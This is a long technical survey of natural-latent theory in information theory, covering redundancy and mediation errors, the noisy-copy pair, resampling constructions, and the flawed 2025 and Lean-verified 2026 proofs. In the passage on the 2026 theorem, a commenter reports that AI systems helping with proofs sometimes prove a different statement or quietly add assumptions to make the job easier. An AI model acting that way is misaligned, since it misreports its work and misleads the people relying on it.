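In the exact case, one can build Ω by listing all the redunds together. According to the post's replies to comments, this needs changing in the approximate case, because the full list may contain much more randomness than any one redund. A commenter sketched a counterexample based on many independent noisy copies, like the 100-bit example. Each bit is a redund with a small error, but a latent containing all of them has an error that grows with their number. The commenter noted that a complete proof would also have to rule out other latents that keep the shared information and drop the noise. Gács and Körner's result about long series suggests that no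 such latent exists.

A different example shows that the conjecture is false for any fixed multiple. Let X1 be a string of n random bits, and let X2 be a copy of X1, except that with probability p the channel erases the whole string. Given X2, the average uncertainty about any one bit of X1 is p bits, so each bit is a redund with an error of p. The latent Ω must therefore contain nearly all of the string.

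First suppose Ω is a function of X1. Erasures are independent of the string, so when one occurs, X2 gives no information about Ω. The redundancy error is therefore p × H(Ω). If this error can be at most 3p, Ω can have at most 3 bits of entropy, even if the string is a million bits long.

Suppose Ω is X2. Then Ω contains the string whenever the copy succeeds, and X2 determines Ω. But X1 doesn't determine whether an erasure took place, so the redundancy error for X1 is the entropy of an event with probability p. No fixed multiple of p bounds this error for every p. The error is about 11 times p when p is one in a thousand, and 21 times p when p is one in a million.

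Compromises between the two also fail. If the error for X1 is only a small multiple of p, Ω cannot reliably record when an erasure has occurred. For small enough p, Ω must then still contain much of the string during most erasures. X2 lacks the string during an erasure, so the resulting error grows with n.

A weaker theorem may still hold, such as one where the permitted error grows with the size of the latent, or one that covers only certain kinds of data. The commenter who proposed the noisy-copy example guessed that maximal redunds might exist when the observables have a sparse, hierarchical structure, and thought that real physical systems tend to have this structure.

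### The order of the measures

Gács–Körner common information, written K, goes at the bottom of the earlier chain of inequalities for mutual information, Wyner's common information C and common entropy G:

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2) ≤ G(X1;X2).

The first inequality holds because X1 and X2 both determine the component label, so all of its entropy counts towards their mutual information.

*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* illustrates the first three quantities, in a reply to a reader, with two cameras filming an elephant in a room, one from the front and one from behind. No detail of one picture determines a detail of the other with certainty, so K is zero. Each picture still helps a lot in predicting the other, so the mutual information is large. Explaining all of the dependence between the pictures requires a fuller description of the room, including details that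 neither camera shows, so C is larger still.

All four measures are equal only when an exact natural latent exists. Karakasis and Saad attribute to M. Kaplan the equivalent condition that X1 can be written as (X1′,V) and X2 as (X2′,V), where X1′ and X2′ are independent given V. If this condition fails, K < I < C. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) gives a new proof of the condition under which the information that two people can extract from long series equals the mutual information.

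The noisy-copy pair meets the condition only at q = 0, where X and Y are identical, and at q = 0.5, where they are independent. The values below are in bits.

| q | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Common entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.989 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.029 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

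The table shows that an approximate natural latent can exist even when there is a large gap between the entropies of the largest exact redund and the smallest exact mediator. Daniel C's suggestion that one exists exactly when this gap is small therefore fails if both must be exact. At q = 0.01 the gap is almost a full bit, yet X is a good approximate natural latent, with a total deterministic error of 0.081 bits. As q falls towards zero, X gets better but the gap widens slightly, then drops to zero at q = 0. The gap between mutual information and Wyner's measure is a better guide at low noise, since it is only 0.07 bits at q = 0.01 and shrinks smoothly to zero with the noise.

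## Trading mediation against redundancy

The smallest mediator has no mediation error, and the largest redund has no redundancy error. A modeller who accepts a little of both errors has many more latents to choose from, but must decide how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

### The Pareto frontier

A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent has a lower error of one kind without a higher error of another. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such latents. Suppose for now that there are two errors, the mediation error and the sum of the deterministic redundancy errors. If an exact natural latent exists, both errors can be zero at once, so there is no tradeoff. Otherwise, lowering one error along the frontier raises the other.

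Alfred and Jeremy point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y are available as latents for any two observables X and Y. Their total errors are I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) respectively, so the lowest attainable total error is at most the smallest of these.

The total error can be much lower. A commenter on the post gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. A constant, a copy of the first string and a copy of the second string each have a total error of k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent.

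The noisy-copy pair has no such latent in the middle. At q = 0.11, its deterministic frontier consists of the constant, X and Y. The latent "both are 0" has the same total redundancy error as X but 0.009 bits more mediation error, so it is not on the frontier. This exclusion depends on adding the two redundancy errors. If a modeller compares them separately, "both are 0" is also Pareto-optimal, because its redundancy errors are 0.25 bits each, while X and Y each have one error of 0.5 bits.

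### Entropy and position on the frontier

Daniel C, in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, shows how to compare deterministic latents that have the same entropy. Let S be the sum of the information that the latent gives about each observable separately:

S = I(X1;Λ) + ... + I(Xn;Λ).

Information adds to one term of this sum for each observable that contains it. For a given entropy, S is therefore largest when the latent contains as much shared information as possible.

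The mediation error is the amount by which the separate uncertainties about the observables, given Λ, exceed the joint uncertainty:

mediation error = H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X|Λ).

The separate terms add up to H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − S. If Λ is a function of the observables, the joint term is H(X) − H(Λ). Writing T for the dependence among the observables before anyone adds a latent, which is H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X), we get

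mediation error = T + H(Λ) − S.

Each redundancy error is H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), so

sum of redundancy errors = nH(Λ) − S.

The data determine T. If H(Λ) is also fixed, each bit added to S reduces both errors by one bit, so the errors trade off only when H(Λ) changes.

With two observables, T is I(X1;X2), and subtracting one equation from the other gives

sum of redundancy errors − mediation error = H(Λ) − I(X1;X2).

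The latent's entropy determines the difference between the mediation and redundancy errors, and S determines how low they are. Mediation error is larger than redundancy error when the latent has less entropy than the observables share, and smaller when it has more. The same equations hold for stochastic latents if we use the stochastic redundancy errors and replace H(Λ) with I(X;Λ).

Daniel C suggests that maximising S is probably computationally easier than working with the mediation and redundancy conditions directly. The post also describes a frontier along which the mediation error gradually falls and the redundancy errors rise as entropy increases. This description needs some qualification if the observables have few values.

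The noisy-copy pair has fifteen deterministic latents but only nine different entropies. None lies between 0.61 and 0.99 bits, so a modeller who wants 0.8 bits has no latent to choose. Maximising S at a fixed entropy also doesn't guarantee a place on the frontier. The latent that records only whether X is 0 and Y is 1 has an entropy of 0.307 bits, and no latent with the same entropy has a larger S. But its mediation error is 0.693 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.500 bits, and a constant latent has less of both.

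Ties also remain. X and Y both have an entropy of 1 bit and an S of 1.5 bits, so maximising S gives no reason to prefer either.

### The resolution of a coin's bias

Carol's two batches of 1000 coin flips show a more gradual trade-off. Suppose the latent records only which of several equal bins between 0 and 1 contains the coin's bias. The table gives approximate errors in bits, which readers can calculate by treating the error in an estimate of the bias as normally distributed.

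| Number of bins | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Deterministic total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.04 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 1.76 | 3.55 |

With coarse bins, either batch almost always reveals the right bin, but the bias can vary a lot within it. The two batches therefore still give information about each other given the bin, which counts as mediation error. With fine bins, little of that information remains, but one batch often leaves several bins plausible. For a nearly fair coin, the standard error of the bias estimated from 1000 flips is about 0.016, which is about the width of one of 64 bins.

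The total is lowest, at about 1.5 bits, with 13 or 14 bins, but any number of bins from 11 to 16 comes within 0.03 bits of that minimum. These latents don't simply refine each other. Knowing which of 13 bins the bias falls in leaves an average of 0.77 bits of uncertainty about which of 14 bins it falls in.

The position of the bin edges is just as underdetermined. If Carol shifts the edges of her 16 bins by half a bin, leaving a half-width bin at each end, the total error falls only from 1.56 to 1.53 bits. Yet, as with Alice's and Bob's rounded temperatures, knowing the old bin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the new one.

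Four times as many flips per batch would halve the standard error, so Carol could use bins half as wide, but the lowest total would stay at about 1.5 bits.

### Whether the first bit is enough

In an online discussion of natural latents, one participant proposed a simpler way to choose the resolution, using an example with 32 coins. Each coin has a different five-bit label, and the probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the coin labelled 00000 to 1 for the coin labelled 11111. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. The full label is an exact mediator between the batches, but its last bits are hard to work out from the flips. Either batch nearly determines the first bit, which indicates roughly whether the coin favours heads or tails. The participant therefore suggested that the first bit alone would be a deterministic natural latent, almost as good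 as the full label.

Another participant replied that the first bit passes the redundancy tests but fails mediation. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time and one that lands heads 95% of the time have the same first bit, so the first batch still helps to predict the second even when the first bit is known. The two-bin row of Carol's table has the same weakness, with 2.93 bits of mediation error.

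The reply accepted the general idea. Dropping bits from the end of the label improves redundancy but worsens mediation, so one could look for a cutoff at which both are acceptable. To turn this into a theorem, one would have to show that such a cutoff always exists when the original latent is good.

The number of flips determines how hard the choice is. Neighbouring coins near the middle differ in bias by about 0.032, while 200 flips estimate the bias with a standard error of about 0.035, so one batch is often not enough to distinguish neighbours. A third participant noted that a million flips would make the case practically exact. The full label would then be nearly a redund, and there would be no need to drop any of its bits. No number of flips is enough for Carol's coin, because its possible biases can be arbitrarily close together.

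### Weights, caps and entropy targets

A modeller can choose a point on the frontier by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Of the bin counts in Carol's table, 16 is best with equal weights, 32 if mediation error counts three times as much as redundancy error, and 8 if redundancy error counts three times as much as mediation error. The weights might come from the modeller's purpose, which the flips don't determine. Someone who wants good predictions would give more weight to mediation error, and someone who needs two observers to agree on a label would give more weight to redundancy error.

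Minimizing a weighted sum can also miss parts of the frontier. In the noisy-copy pair, "both are 0" is Pareto-optimal if the redundancy errors are kept separate, but it never minimizes a weighted sum with positive weights. Its weighted redundancy error is the average of those of X and Y, so at least one of them has a weighted redundancy error no higher than that. X and Y also have no mediation error, while "both are 0" has some.

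One can instead cap one error and minimise the other. In Carol's table, the coarsest qualifying latent has 16 bins if mediation error is capped at 0.55 bits, and 32 if it is capped at 0.5 bits. The cap is as arbitrary as a weight, and a small change in it can abruptly change the result. For the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, any cap on mediation error from 0.01 up to 0.5 bits leaves X, Y, "both are 0" and "both are 1" tied on the sum of their redundancy errors. A cap also favours stochastic latents over deterministic ones, because a stochastic latent can use a private coin flip to meet the cap exactly.

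Choosing an entropy directly does not guarantee a good latent or a unique one. A natural target is I(X;Y), because a deterministic latent with that entropy has a mediation error equal to the sum of its redundancy errors. For the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, the target is 0.5001 bits, and the deterministic latent with the nearest entropy, 0.4999 bits, records only whether X and Y match. That gives no information about either observable on its own, so S is zero. The mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors are both 1 bit, which is very large. In Carol's case, a target of 4 bits would fix the number of equal bins at 16, but not where the edges go.

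One can also reach the frontier without choosing a target beforehand. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post whose main proof later failed, suggests starting from a known latent and improving it in a specific direction until it reaches an optimum. The starting point and direction then determine which optimum is reached, as the weights otherwise would.

### The resampling construction

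All of these methods search among candidates. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* instead shows how to construct a latent from the joint distribution. The latent, X′, is a list of fresh draws X1′, ..., Xn′, where each Xi′ is drawn from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables. The draws are independent of each other given the original data.

Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To make X1′, we use the 1000 rolls in X2 and X3 to work out which biases are plausible, draw one at random, and simulate 500 new rolls with it. We then make X2′ from X1 and X3, and X3′ from X1 and X2, drawing a new bias each time. The new rolls have nearly the same bias as the old ones, but the accidental details of the old rolls are gone. The intuition behind the method is that resampling keeps information that all the observables contain and discards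 information that only one of them contains.

For this latent, low redundancy error guarantees low mediation error. Let Xrest stand for all the observables except Xj. By construction, Xj′ has the same joint distribution with Xrest as Xj does, so H(Xrest|Xj) = H(Xrest|Xj′). The stochastic redundancy error for Xj is therefore

I(X′;Xrest|Xj) = H(Xrest|Xj′) − H(Xrest|Xj,X′).

The whole of X′ gives at least as much information about Xrest as Xj′ alone, so H(Xrest|Xj′) is at least H(Xrest|X′). The right side is then at least I(Xj;Xrest|X′), the dependence left between Xj and the other observables given X′.

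### Competitive optimality

X′ need not be on the Pareto frontier, but the post proves that it is competitively optimal, meaning that its errors are at most a fixed multiple of those of any other latent. Suppose some latent Λ has a mediation error of at most m and strong stochastic redundancy errors of at most r each. Then each strong redundancy error of X′ is at most

9m + 7r,

and its mediation error obeys the same limit. So if X′ turns out badly, no latent can be very good.

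The proof requires at least three observables. Its four steps, written here with mutual information, are as follows.

1. Any two observables are nearly independent given the third. X1 alone gives nearly everything that the observables reveal about Λ, and Λ explains nearly all the dependence between X2 and X3. This gives I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ m + r.
2. X1 and X2 together give nearly everything that the data reveal about X′. X3 played no part in drawing X3′. It did help to determine X1′, but by the first step it added at most m + r bits to what X2 gave, and the same goes for X2′. So I(X′;X3|X1,X2) ≤ 2(m + r).
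3. Λ nearly mediates between X′ and the observables. Each observable adds little about X′ when the others are known, and the observables are nearly independent given Λ, so they cannot reveal much about X′ jointly either. Counting the errors gives I(X′;X2,X3|X1,Λ) ≤ 5m + 4r.
4. X1 can stand in for Λ at a cost of at most r, which gives I(X′;X2,X3|X1) ≤ 5m + 5r.

For three observables, this way of counting gives smaller multiples than the post's 9 and 7. The post gets these figures by combining diagrams, using rules from *Some Rules For An Algebra Of Bayes Nets* that limit how much error each combination adds.

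The post tests the method on the 24 instruments that measure a normally distributed quantity θ with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The program receives only the joint distribution of the readings. The errors below are stochastic and measured in bits.

| | θ itself | Resampled readings X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy error | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy error | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

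The resampled latent has almost the same errors as θ, although the program was not given θ. That is a good result for the method, but neither latent is natural in the strong sense. A single reading shares only 1.13 bits with the other 23 together, which is less than the redundancy error.

The post concludes that no latent for this system can have 9m + 7r below 2.13 bits. Even if that is correct, the bound would allow an exact mediator with a redundancy error of 0.31 bits, about a seventh of θ's redundancy error. The steps above also cover only three observables. With 24, the second and third steps add an error for every extra observable, so the constants need a separate argument. Grouping the readings into three batches before resampling would avoid this problem.

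A reader asked how to apply the method to a large language model. One of the post's authors answered that it is useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for instance when designing a test environment whose natural latents are known. Researchers would more typically find a candidate latent by other means and then check whether it meets the conditions.

### A flawed theorem for two observables

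*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* tried to prove a related result for two observables. It starts from a latent Λ with small stochastic redundancy errors and draws a new latent Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. Once X2 is known, X1 gives no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is zero. The post claimed that the other is at most about nine times the original errors.

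Alfred and Jeremy found a mistake in the proof, and then counterexamples in which the ratio has no upper limit. The proof shrinks all the errors together and then replaces KL divergence with a squared distance. This is a good approximation only if the two distributions assign nearly equal probabilities to each outcome. Shrinking the errors doesn't ensure that, because no matter how rare an outcome becomes, it can still be twice as likely under one distribution as under the other.

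In the comments, the post's authors proved a weaker result. If one changes a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, and then changes the result to satisfy the other, the KL divergence of the original from the final distribution is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. However, the final latent's own errors are not guaranteed to be small.

The mistake does not affect the theorem about X′ for three observables, whose proof uses neither the shrinking step nor the squared distance.

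### A rule without a unique latent

Once the observables are fixed, the modeller has no choices to make in constructing X′. In the noisy-copy pair, X′ is Y flipped with probability q, and Y′ is X flipped independently with the same probability. The latent (X′,Y′) treats the two observables alike, so the modeller doesn't have to break the tie between X and Y.

The latent (X′,Y′) is not the best one, though. At q = 0.11, its mediation error is 0.096 bits and its stochastic redundancy errors are 0.213 bits each, for a total of 0.523. Wyner's bit has a stochastic total of 0.358, and even a constant does slightly better than (X′,Y′), at 0.500. The theorem does not cover two observables. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that X′ is within a fixed factor of the best latent, so other latents may also be within that factor and may have lower errors than X′.

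Two modellers who follow the recipe also get different values from the same data, because each makes separate random draws. In this example, (X′,Y′) still has 1 bit of entropy given X and Y. The modellers agree on the probabilities that define the latent, but not on its value in a given case.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* constructs the latent another way. It resamples one randomly chosen variable at a time, many times, and defines the latent as whatever information survives. If the variables are genomes, each new genome will match the others wherever they all agree. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the new one will have it about 10% of the time.

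How much information survives depends on how much one resamples. At q = 0.11, (X′,Y′) still has 0.83 bits of information about the original pair after a single round of simultaneous resampling. If a modeller instead redraws X and Y in turn, the current pair has only 0.008 bits after ten redraws, and this falls towards zero as the process continues. For any two observables with finitely many values, the only information that survives indefinitely is the label of the connected component, which is the largest exact redund.

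## Removing noise from a latent

For the noisy-copy pair, resampling produces a latent with 1 bit of its own randomness. Adding such noise to a latent doesn't change the stochastic errors, so every latent has infinitely many equally good alternatives, some with a million more bits of entropy.

Requiring the latent to be a function of the observables removes this freedom. Apart from the names of its values, such a latent is just a way of grouping the observables' joint values, so if there are finitely many joint values, there are finitely many latents. The four-by-four table that splits into two blocks has eight possible outcomes, which can be grouped in 4140 ways. The requirement also limits the redundancy errors. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves that if Λ is a function of X and Y, then H(Λ|X) is at most H(Y|X), because once X is known, only uncertainty about Y can leave Λ uncertain.

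But some of the best latents, such as temperatures and biases, are not functions of the data. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples, and either observation alone gives nearly as much information about the temperature as both together. The temperature then approximately meets the stochastic conditions, although nobody could work out its exact value from the mirror or the skin. A deterministic latent could record only whether the mirror fogs at that temperature. Such a latent works only if goose pimples appear over about the same range of temperatures.

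It is not obvious that such a replacement always exists, or how much error it adds.

### When the errors are zero

If a latent Λ has no stochastic error, a deterministic latent with no error also exists. When Λ has no redundancy error, it can reveal nothing about the data except which connected component of the table they are in.

With no mediation error, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, yet each determines the component label. Two independent variables can both determine a quantity only if that quantity is constant, so Λ must determine the label. Λ and the label therefore give the same information about the data, and this makes the label a mediator too and the rest of Λ noise.

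This argument does not extend to small errors, because a single stray cell can join all the components into one.

### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. They conjectured that if some latent has three stochastic errors of at most ε, then some latent has deterministic errors of roughly ε, and said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to test for in a dataset, because one can look for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. The conjecture would let a modeller who found such a triple replace the latent with a function of the data.

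Four months later, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof with a bound of 9ε. Its first step was to redraw the latent from X2 alone, which gives the joint distribution that *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* defines:

P[X1, X2, Λ′ = λ] = P[X1, X2] P[Λ = λ | X2].

This removes one redundancy error, and the resampling post claimed that the other is at most 9ε.

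By symmetry, the same limit holds for the mediation error. The stochastic conditions require each of X1, X2 and Λ to make the other two independent, so the three variables have interchangeable roles. Redrawing X1 from X2 produces exactly the same joint distribution as redrawing Λ from X2. The claim about resampling therefore also applies with X1 and Λ exchanged, and in that form it limits the mediation error.

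The next step was to improve Λ′, keeping the zero error at zero, until no error could be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that at such an optimum, any two values of the latent that are both possible for the same data make identical predictions about X1. Merging those two values leaves the mediation error unchanged and cannot increase either redundancy error. Once every such pair is merged, each outcome of the observables allows only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of the data.

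### The flaw

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the constant but instead found that the squared distance in the resampling proof can be a poor approximation to KL divergence. If an outcome has probability 100z under one distribution and z under another, the divergence of the first from the second is about 2.2 times what the approximation gives, however small z is. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio between the two probabilities increases.

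In their first counterexample, almost all the probability was on one outcome, and resampling multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than 10. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches but took them for rounding errors, according to the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Lorell then made the counterexample more extreme, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and found that the factor had no upper limit.

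For a simpler example of how this can happen, let X1 and X2 be bits that are each 0 about half the time. They always agree, except that one time in a billion X1 is 0 and X2 is 1. The latent is 0 when X1 is 0, and a fair coin flip when X1 is 1. Given X1, learning X2 reveals nothing about the latent, so that redundancy error is zero. Given X2, learning X1 adds information about it only because of the rare mismatch, so the other redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit.

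We now redraw the latent from X2. In a mismatch, X2 is 1, so the new latent has a 50% chance of being 1. If X1 is 0 and the latent is 1, a mismatch must have occurred. Given X1, a mismatch had a probability of one in 500 million, so learning of it provides about 29 bits. The redundancy error for X1 is therefore about 15 billionths of a bit, or 15 times the larger of the original errors. If the mismatch happened one time in 10¹⁸, the factor would be about 30.

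Redrawing the latent from X1 would do no harm in this example. But a modeller could not rely on choosing the right observable, because adding a second, independent pair with the roles reversed would make both choices bad.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote at the time that they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. They considered measuring errors differently, and in October 2025 Lorell proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that resampling works with a measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. Under this measure, the number of bits an outcome adds is at most the larger of its probabilities under the two distributions, so a rare mismatch cannot add 29 times its probability. Lorell left open whether the rest of the theory should adopt the measure.

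They also considered ignoring the latent and comparing only the distributions over the observables. This makes the redundancy conditions trivial. The first condition describes the distribution P[X]P[Λ|X1], which always gives P[X] when summed over the values of Λ, so the error would be zero for every latent.

### What noise gains in the noisy-copy pair

Harwood and Gillen compared the best deterministic and stochastic latents for two binary observables. In the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, the lowest total error for a deterministic latent is 0.500 bits, while Wyner's hidden bit, which is stochastic, has a total error of 0.358 bits. One therefore cannot always remove noise from a latent without increasing the total error.

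A noisier bit has an even lower total error. Suppose the latent copies X 45% of the time, copies Y 45% of the time and is a fair coin flip the other 10%, without recording which it did. When X and Y differ, the latent is equally likely to match either one. When they agree, it matches them about 95% of the time. Its mediation error is 0.072 bits and each stochastic redundancy error is 0.102 bits, for a total of 0.275. Wyner's bit has no mediation error, but its redundancy errors are 0.179 bits each.

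The next table compares the total error, in bits, of the best latent of this symmetric kind with that of the best deterministic latent at other noise levels.

| q | Best deterministic latent | Its total error | Symmetric noisy bit (stochastic total) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | X or Y | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | X or Y | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | X or Y | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
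| 0.20 | A constant | 0.278 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | A constant | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

Noise in the latent helps most near the point where X and the constant tie, because a noisy bit can be a compromise between the two, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. As the noise in the data increases, the compromise gets closer to a coin flip, which is equivalent to a constant. Harwood reports that the best stochastic and deterministic totals are equal from q = 0.25 onwards.

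Alfred and Jeremy found the symmetric bit by numerical search and proved that no small change to it reduces the total error. They think it is the best stochastic latent for this pair, but their proof does not rule out a better latent that is very different from it. The highest ratio they found was 1.818. Changing the probabilities of X and Y did not seem to increase it, and searches over pairs of three-valued observables found ratios of about 1.79. The larger searches were less reliable because the optimiser often got stuck at latents that were only locally best.

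They also tried to turn this evidence into a proof by treating a stochastic latent as a mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its components' errors. A proof needs the opposite bound, a limit on how much mixing can reduce the errors. In the example above, mixing reduces the total from an average of 0.5 bits to 0.275 bits. The inequalities they tried gave no finite limit on the ratio between these two totals.

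Scoring a latent by its largest error instead of the sum of its errors changes the comparison. One reader of the bounty post proposed a noisy bit very similar to the one above as a counterexample, because its largest error was less than a fifth of that of every alternative on a list. The reader then found a better alternative, the latent that records whether both observables are 1, whose largest error was about 2.5 times the noisy bit's. At q = 0.11, this latent has a largest error of 0.250 bits, compared with 0.500 for X, although its total error is slightly higher than X's.

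### The theorem of August 2026

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof for any two observables with finitely many values. There is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution, some function f satisfies

deterministic total error of f(X1,X2) ≤ C × stochastic total error of Λ

for every latent Λ. C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values the observables have. For a given distribution, the same f works for every Λ, so the modeller does not need a different function for each stochastic latent.

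Lorell spent about a month developing the proof with large language models in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. This rules out an invalid step like the one in the 2025 proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. One commenter pointed out that AI systems can end up proving something else, and another had seen them add assumptions to make a job easier. The second commenter had independently written a Lean version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, and later derived it from Lorell's proof with a little connecting code.

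The first value of C was 1771, far above the 9 of the failed proof. A contributor working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable lowered it to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96, the best value reported so far. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the true constant is about 1.84, but another contributor has since given a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948, which leaves a range of 1.948 to 96. Some distribution must therefore do at least slightly worse than the noisy-copy pair.

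The same contributor extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The first version covered only weak redundancy, which leaves out one observable at a time. Later versions also cover strong redundancy and the cases in between.

### Capping the mediation error

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem that would not allow a trade-off between the two kinds of error. It would require the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. A reader posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5, and the contributor agreed that this version is false.

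The counterexample uses the noisy-copy pair. Let V be a latent that shows X with probability p and is otherwise blank, where a private coin decides which. When V is blank, all the dependence between X and Y remains. When V shows X, none remains, but Y leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty about X, where h(q) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q. The errors are therefore

mediation error = (1 − p) I(X;Y)

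redundancy errors = 0 and p h(q).

With q = 0.11 and p = 0.01, V has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors that total 0.005 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.500 bits, which is just over the cap. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least h(q), or 0.500 bits. X meets the cap and has exactly that much redundancy error, so the best permitted deterministic latent has 100 times as much as V. In general the factor is 1/p, so no fixed multiple of V's redundancy error is enough.

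This happens because a stochastic latent can use a private coin to choose between two deterministic ones. As p goes from 0 to 1, the errors of V move in a straight line from those of the constant to those of X. The combinations of errors that stochastic latents can achieve therefore form a convex region, while deterministic latents achieve only a finite set of points. If a cap is slightly below the error of one deterministic latent, it can force a modeller limited to deterministic latents to switch to another with very different errors.

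A slightly looser cap avoids the problem in this example. If the deterministic latent is allowed 0.01 bits more mediation error than V, the constant qualifies whenever p is below about 0.02, so the factor never exceeds about 50. If it is allowed twice V's mediation error, the constant qualifies for p up to one half, and the factor never exceeds 2. The example doesn't show whether a theorem with such a cap holds for all distributions.

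The example is consistent with Lorell's theorem because the theorem concerns total error. V's total error is a weighted average of the total errors of X and the constant, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. The symmetric noisy bit does have a lower total error than both, because it does not record whether it is copying X, copying Y or flipping a coin.

### What the theorem adds to uniqueness

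Suppose some stochastic latent Λ has a total error of e bits, and let Δ be the deterministic latent that the theorem provides. Apply the earlier results on mediators and redunds twice, first with Λ as the mediator and then with Δ. Adding the two inequalities gives

H(Δ|Λ) + I(Λ;X1,X2|Δ) ≤ (C + 1)e.

If the right side is small, Λ nearly determines Δ, and someone who knows Δ learns little more about the data from Λ. Λ is then approximately Δ plus noise, even if nobody can remove the noise by deleting part of Λ. Every other stochastic latent with a total error of at most e is related to the same Δ in the same way. Two modellers with good but noisy latents therefore have nearly the same information about the data, and each could work out Δ from their own latent.

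Δ is unique only to within a similar margin. The earlier bound on the distance between two natural latents implies that any two deterministic latents within the theorem's limit are at most 2Ce bits apart. The table below gives the limits for e = 0.001 bits.

| C | Δ's total error | Limit on the difference between Λ and Δ | Limit on the distance between two such Δs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.948 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
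| 96 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.192 |
| 1771 | 1.771 | 1.772 | 3.542 |

The first row assumes that the lower bound is the true value, which nobody has proved.

The theorem is useful only if Ce is well below the information that the observables share, because a constant latent has a total error equal to that information. For the noisy-copy pair at q = 0.11, the theorem with C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 26 bits, while a constant latent has a total error of half a bit. Two binary observables can share at most 1 bit, so for them the theorem improves on a constant latent only if e is below about 0.01.

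The guarantee is also empty for Carol's two batches of 1000 coin flips. The coin's bias has a stochastic total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem only ensures that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 96 bits. But the two batches share only 3.9 bits of information, and sorting the bias into 13 or 14 bins gave a total error of about 1.5 bits. The shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in size, so it would not exceed 96 bits until each batch had around 10⁵⁸ flips.

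Even with a large constant, the theorem shows that nearly perfect latents do not depend on noise for any pair of observables with finitely many values. If the best stochastic errors shrink to zero over a series of larger and larger systems, the best deterministic errors cannot stay large, a possibility that was open before the theorem.

### Finding the deterministic latent

Lorell's theorem guarantees that Δ exists but gives no practical way to find it. A modeller could check every grouping of the joint outcomes, but the number of groupings grows quickly. Two three-valued observables have 21,147 groupings if all nine joint outcomes are possible, two four-valued observables have about 10 billion, and two five-valued observables have about 5 × 10¹⁸.

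The failed proof at least described a procedure in which a modeller would redraw the latent, improve it and then merge values that made the same predictions. Lorell has published no version of the new proof in ordinary prose, and wrote that he would really like a constructive one. A proof with a smaller constant might also help. One contributor expects a proof of a nearly exact bound to reveal much more about the structure of the problem, whereas a proof of a bound like 500 could rely on steps that have little to do with that structure.

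In an earlier attempt at a construction, a participant in the bounty discussion considered two flips of a coin whose bias is k or 1 − k with equal probability. These flips are a noisy-copy pair, and the bias is Wyner's hidden bit. One difficulty is that the construction has to switch from a varying latent to a constant one as k approaches one half. The participant tried grouping the outcomes of the flips and grouping the values of the bias, but could not find a rule that switched at the right point.

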